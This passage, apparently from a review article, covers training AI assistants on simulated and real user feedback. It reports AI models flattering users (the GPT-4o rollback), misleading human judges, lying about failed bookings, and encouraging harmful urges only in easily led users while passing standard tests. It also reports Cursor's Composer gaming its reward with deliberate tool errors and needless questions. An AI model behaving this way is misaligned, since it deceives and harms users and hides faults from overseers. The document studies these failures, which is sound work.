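Changing the credit method raised success by more than six points with either partner, while changing the partner made a difference of less than one point. But the agent with state-based credit had first imitated 33 of its own successful conversations, which the GRPO agent hadn't, so the new credit method may not account for all of the improvement. For the smaller agent, both methods started with this imitation step, and state-based credit still did much better. Writing notes without grouping the turns didn't help.

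The smaller agent may have gained more from training with the harder partner. With state-based credit, it reached 76.8% after training with hidden sentences and 72.9% after training with clear users. This 3.9-point difference is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between repeated training runs of a single set-up.

The evidence from the shop is weaker. State-based credit raised the larger agent's success with hidden sentences from 39.2% to 42.7%, but ordinary training with a mixture of users reached 41.7%. The new method also received partial credit for failed tasks there, so the effect of grouping turns is hard to isolate.

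### When a harder partner teaches robustness

A partner can be harder to work with because it expresses the same information differently or because it leaves information out. An assistant can learn to understand unusual wording, since the message still contains what it needs. But if the message omits the only word that distinguishes Friday from Saturday, and both are equally likely, an assistant that books immediately will pick the right day half the time, however much it practises. It can do better by asking, but it will learn to ask only if its training links the question to the success that followed.

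By this standard, Suh and colleagues' assistant learned something useful from the fine-tuned simulator. It did much better with realistic simulated users than an assistant trained with basic role-played users, and it did no worse with the easier role-played users. Unskilled partners in Fictitious Co-Play helped for a similar reason, because the agent could see what they were doing and find a better response. When Bao and colleagues hid sentences, this mostly made the task harder under ordinary GRPO. With better credit assignment for individual turns, an agent could learn to handle missing information even by training with clear users, because they also leave some details for later.

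Bao and colleagues' markers also make the problem easier to notice than it would be with most real users, who give no sign when they leave something out. The researchers didn't test their agents with people.

The assistants and agents trained in these experiments had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The largest one tested with people was Wu and colleagues' model, which had 8 billion. A larger assistant might already understand terse or confusing users and gain less from practising with them. It might also be better at finding and exploiting a simulator's weaknesses. GPT-4o's lower score with UserLM suggests that size doesn't remove the problem, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and that test also used simulated users.

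## Learning from real users: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An assistant in everyday use does not need simulated users, because real users can supply the reward by rating its replies, correcting them or keeping the work it produces. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company withdrew the new version within days because the model had begun to flatter people.

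### What happened

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

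The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and used newer training data.

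### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

The updated model was more sycophantic, but OpenAI only suspected that the new signal had caused this. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It believed that these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably made the shift larger. Memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

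OpenAI was more definite about why it had missed the problem. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different people at random, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

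The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both.

### How approval can favour the worse answer

A thumbs-up is used to measure how much a reply helped, but the user gives it just after reading the reply and may not know whether the reply is right. An agent can earn more thumbs-ups by helping more or by making its replies more pleasant to read.

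Suppose many users each plan to open a food stall but forget to include the rent, so each stall would lose $500 a month. Some users get a reply that praises the plan, and others get one that points out the missing rent. Among those who vote, 90% approve of the praise and 70% approve of the correction. Nobody who reads the praise changes the plan, while half of those who read the correction drop it. After six months, the first group has lost $3,000 each and the second $1,500 on average. The votes don't reflect these losses because users voted within seconds of reading the reply.

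A developer would normally combine approval with other signals. Say the main reward gives the praise 0.6 and the correction 0.7, and let w be the share of the total that comes from approval:

$$R=(1-w)\times\text{main reward}+w\times\text{approval}.$$

The correction scores 0.7 whatever w is, and the praise scores 0.6 + 0.3w, so training favours the praise once w exceeds one third. Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 would be harmless separately, but together they would raise the praise's score to 0.72. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, that lead of 0.02 would take a model from giving the two replies equally often to praising the plan 88% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so this example illustrates its suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

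People do give flattery higher ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot adjusted either to endorse the user's actions or not to. People rated the flattering version's replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. It also left them more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

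The researchers couldn't check who had been at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Another experiment had a clearer standard, because its 804 participants each imagined being the person online voters had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Flattery lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and again raised the quality ratings by 9%. Cheng and colleagues' 2026 version in *Science* reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all and reaches the same conclusion.

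### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

Two research groups had warned of such problems in 2024. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks that have right answers. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a program to predict people's judgements and using its predictions as the reward. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

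For the questions, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to build a similar reward for programs. Because people tend to check programs with a few simple tests, the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

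They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after this training. The readers had three minutes per answer, the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, reward from similar judgements | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
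| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All judgements that were mistaken, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct than before. In the first column, people did worse than a coin toss. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

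When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the judgements caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and the readers had little time to read passages of about 5,000 tokens. If a developer paid for more careful judgements, models would have less opportunity to persuade people that wrong answers were correct.

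### Harm aimed at a few users

A model trained on ratings from paid judges usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, but when the rater is the user, the model can pick up clues from the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model would do with those clues.

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new ratings for the updated model after each round. In one setting, users asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about urges such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged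 those urges.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were easily led. The model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. This gets more reward than treating everyone alike, because the other 98% would rate harmful advice poorly. The behavior is also hard to find, since someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with an easily led user. Standard tests for sycophancy and offensive language showed no change.

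Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three quarters of the data, did little to reduce the model's harmful advice, although it raised its scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

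Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It used automated classifiers to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A severe risk of giving users false beliefs was the most common severe kind, found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among the conversations they rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative. Many soon regretted it,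 including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

This is evidence from real users that approval and harm can occur together, but it doesn't show that training on approval caused the harm. People who click the buttons may also differ from those who don't, and many users who regret a message never say so in the same conversation.

### An experiment with hearts

The most direct test with real users came from Meta, whose chatbot lets people mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety. Only the weight on the prediction differed between versions. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million user messages.

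| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had given no sign of leaving. The version with the highest weight on hearts answered one person's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The KL penalty in Han and colleagues' method didn't prevent the overuse of "bye", which is an ordinary English word.

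Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% rise means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. Nearly everything the model learned about approval came from a tiny and probably unusual group of users.

The fall in helpfulness is less certain than the rise in hearts because the helpfulness score came from a program that predicts paid judges' preferences. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may have wanted a warmer tone but were probably less likely to want the conversation to end early.

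### When learning from users works

Training on what users do can also improve a product. The code editor Cursor suggests changes as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts one by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion earns

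$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

on average, so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%. After training on live use, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor later trained Composer, an agent that edits code on request, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, using the latest responses from users. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The agent was also about 10% faster, and the added speed alone may have pleased users.

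Composer also learned to exploit its reward. At first, the developers discarded examples with incorrect tool use, so Composer learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking questions to avoid risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This made asking safe even when the request was clear, and the developers had to change the reward. Wu and colleagues' method for training assistants, by contrast, rewards a question only if the rest of the conversation goes better.

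Ordinary conversation also contains useful feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used conversations from WildChat. When a user replied with a complaint or asked for something different, the researchers had a Llama model rewrite the earlier reply in light of the user's message. They discarded poor rewrites and trained the model to prefer the rest to the original replies. Ten people then compared replies on 50 turns each, and preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's in 72.6% of cases.

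That comparison doesn't show how much the users' comments contributed. In an automated test against ChatGPT's replies, the original Llama model won 32.5% of the time and the trained model 52.0%. A model trained on rewrites made without the comments won 46.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on them. Some comments may also not have matched the replies they were paired with, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with new text from Llama. Without the step that discarded poor rewrites, the method gained only 2.5 points.

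### Approval, corrections and later outcomes

A developer learns much more from a correction than from a thumbs-down, because a correction includes what the user wanted instead. Corrections are also far more common than praise. Jin and colleagues classed 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as positive. *WildReward* (2026), which uses a narrower category, found that 17% of follow-up messages expressed negative feedback and about 82% expressed none.

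But people can correct only the mistakes they notice. The user with the food stall would not complain that the reply had left out the rent. Some users also complain when an assistant is right, such as when it correctly refuses a request, and *WildReward* describes these complaints as a source of noise. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals for the same reason.

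Measuring outcomes later gives mistakes time to appear. *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub first judged Copilot, its programming assistant, by how often people accepted its suggestions. This can favour many short, simple suggestions because they are easy to accept, so GitHub also began to count how much accepted text stayed in the code. Its newer model increased that amount by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Even this measure can miss a bug that nobody has found yet. When an assistant gives advice about a job or a relationship, its developer may never learn how things turned out.

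Whether a user returns to the assistant is also a later outcome, but it is a poor measure of whether the assistant helped. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help in the food stall example if the user gave a rating after paying the rent, but counting return visits could reward the same flattery.

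### What changes when the partner is a person

Training an agent on real users avoids the main fault of a simulator, which is that it doesn't behave like them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. An agent that learns from real users also has little to gain from a private code, because a person who can't understand a reply is unlikely to approve of it.

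Learning from real users creates a new problem because the agent can learn to exploit weaknesses that people really have. The 2017 bargaining agent would say "Deal" before making a counter-offer, a trick that apparently worked on its simulated partner. If it had worked on people too, the test with people would have counted it as an improvement. Testing agents with different partners exposed most of the failures in earlier cases, but it can't expose a habit that works on nearly everyone.

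Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to do their work, and that a reward that truly captures what users want can only lead to a better model. A programmer will probably notice when their code breaks. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study could see and run each program, and they still accepted nearly half of the faulty ones.

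Finding such habits requires a measure that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased. Wen and colleagues had an answer key and a full set of program tests. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to stopping a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B test results look good.
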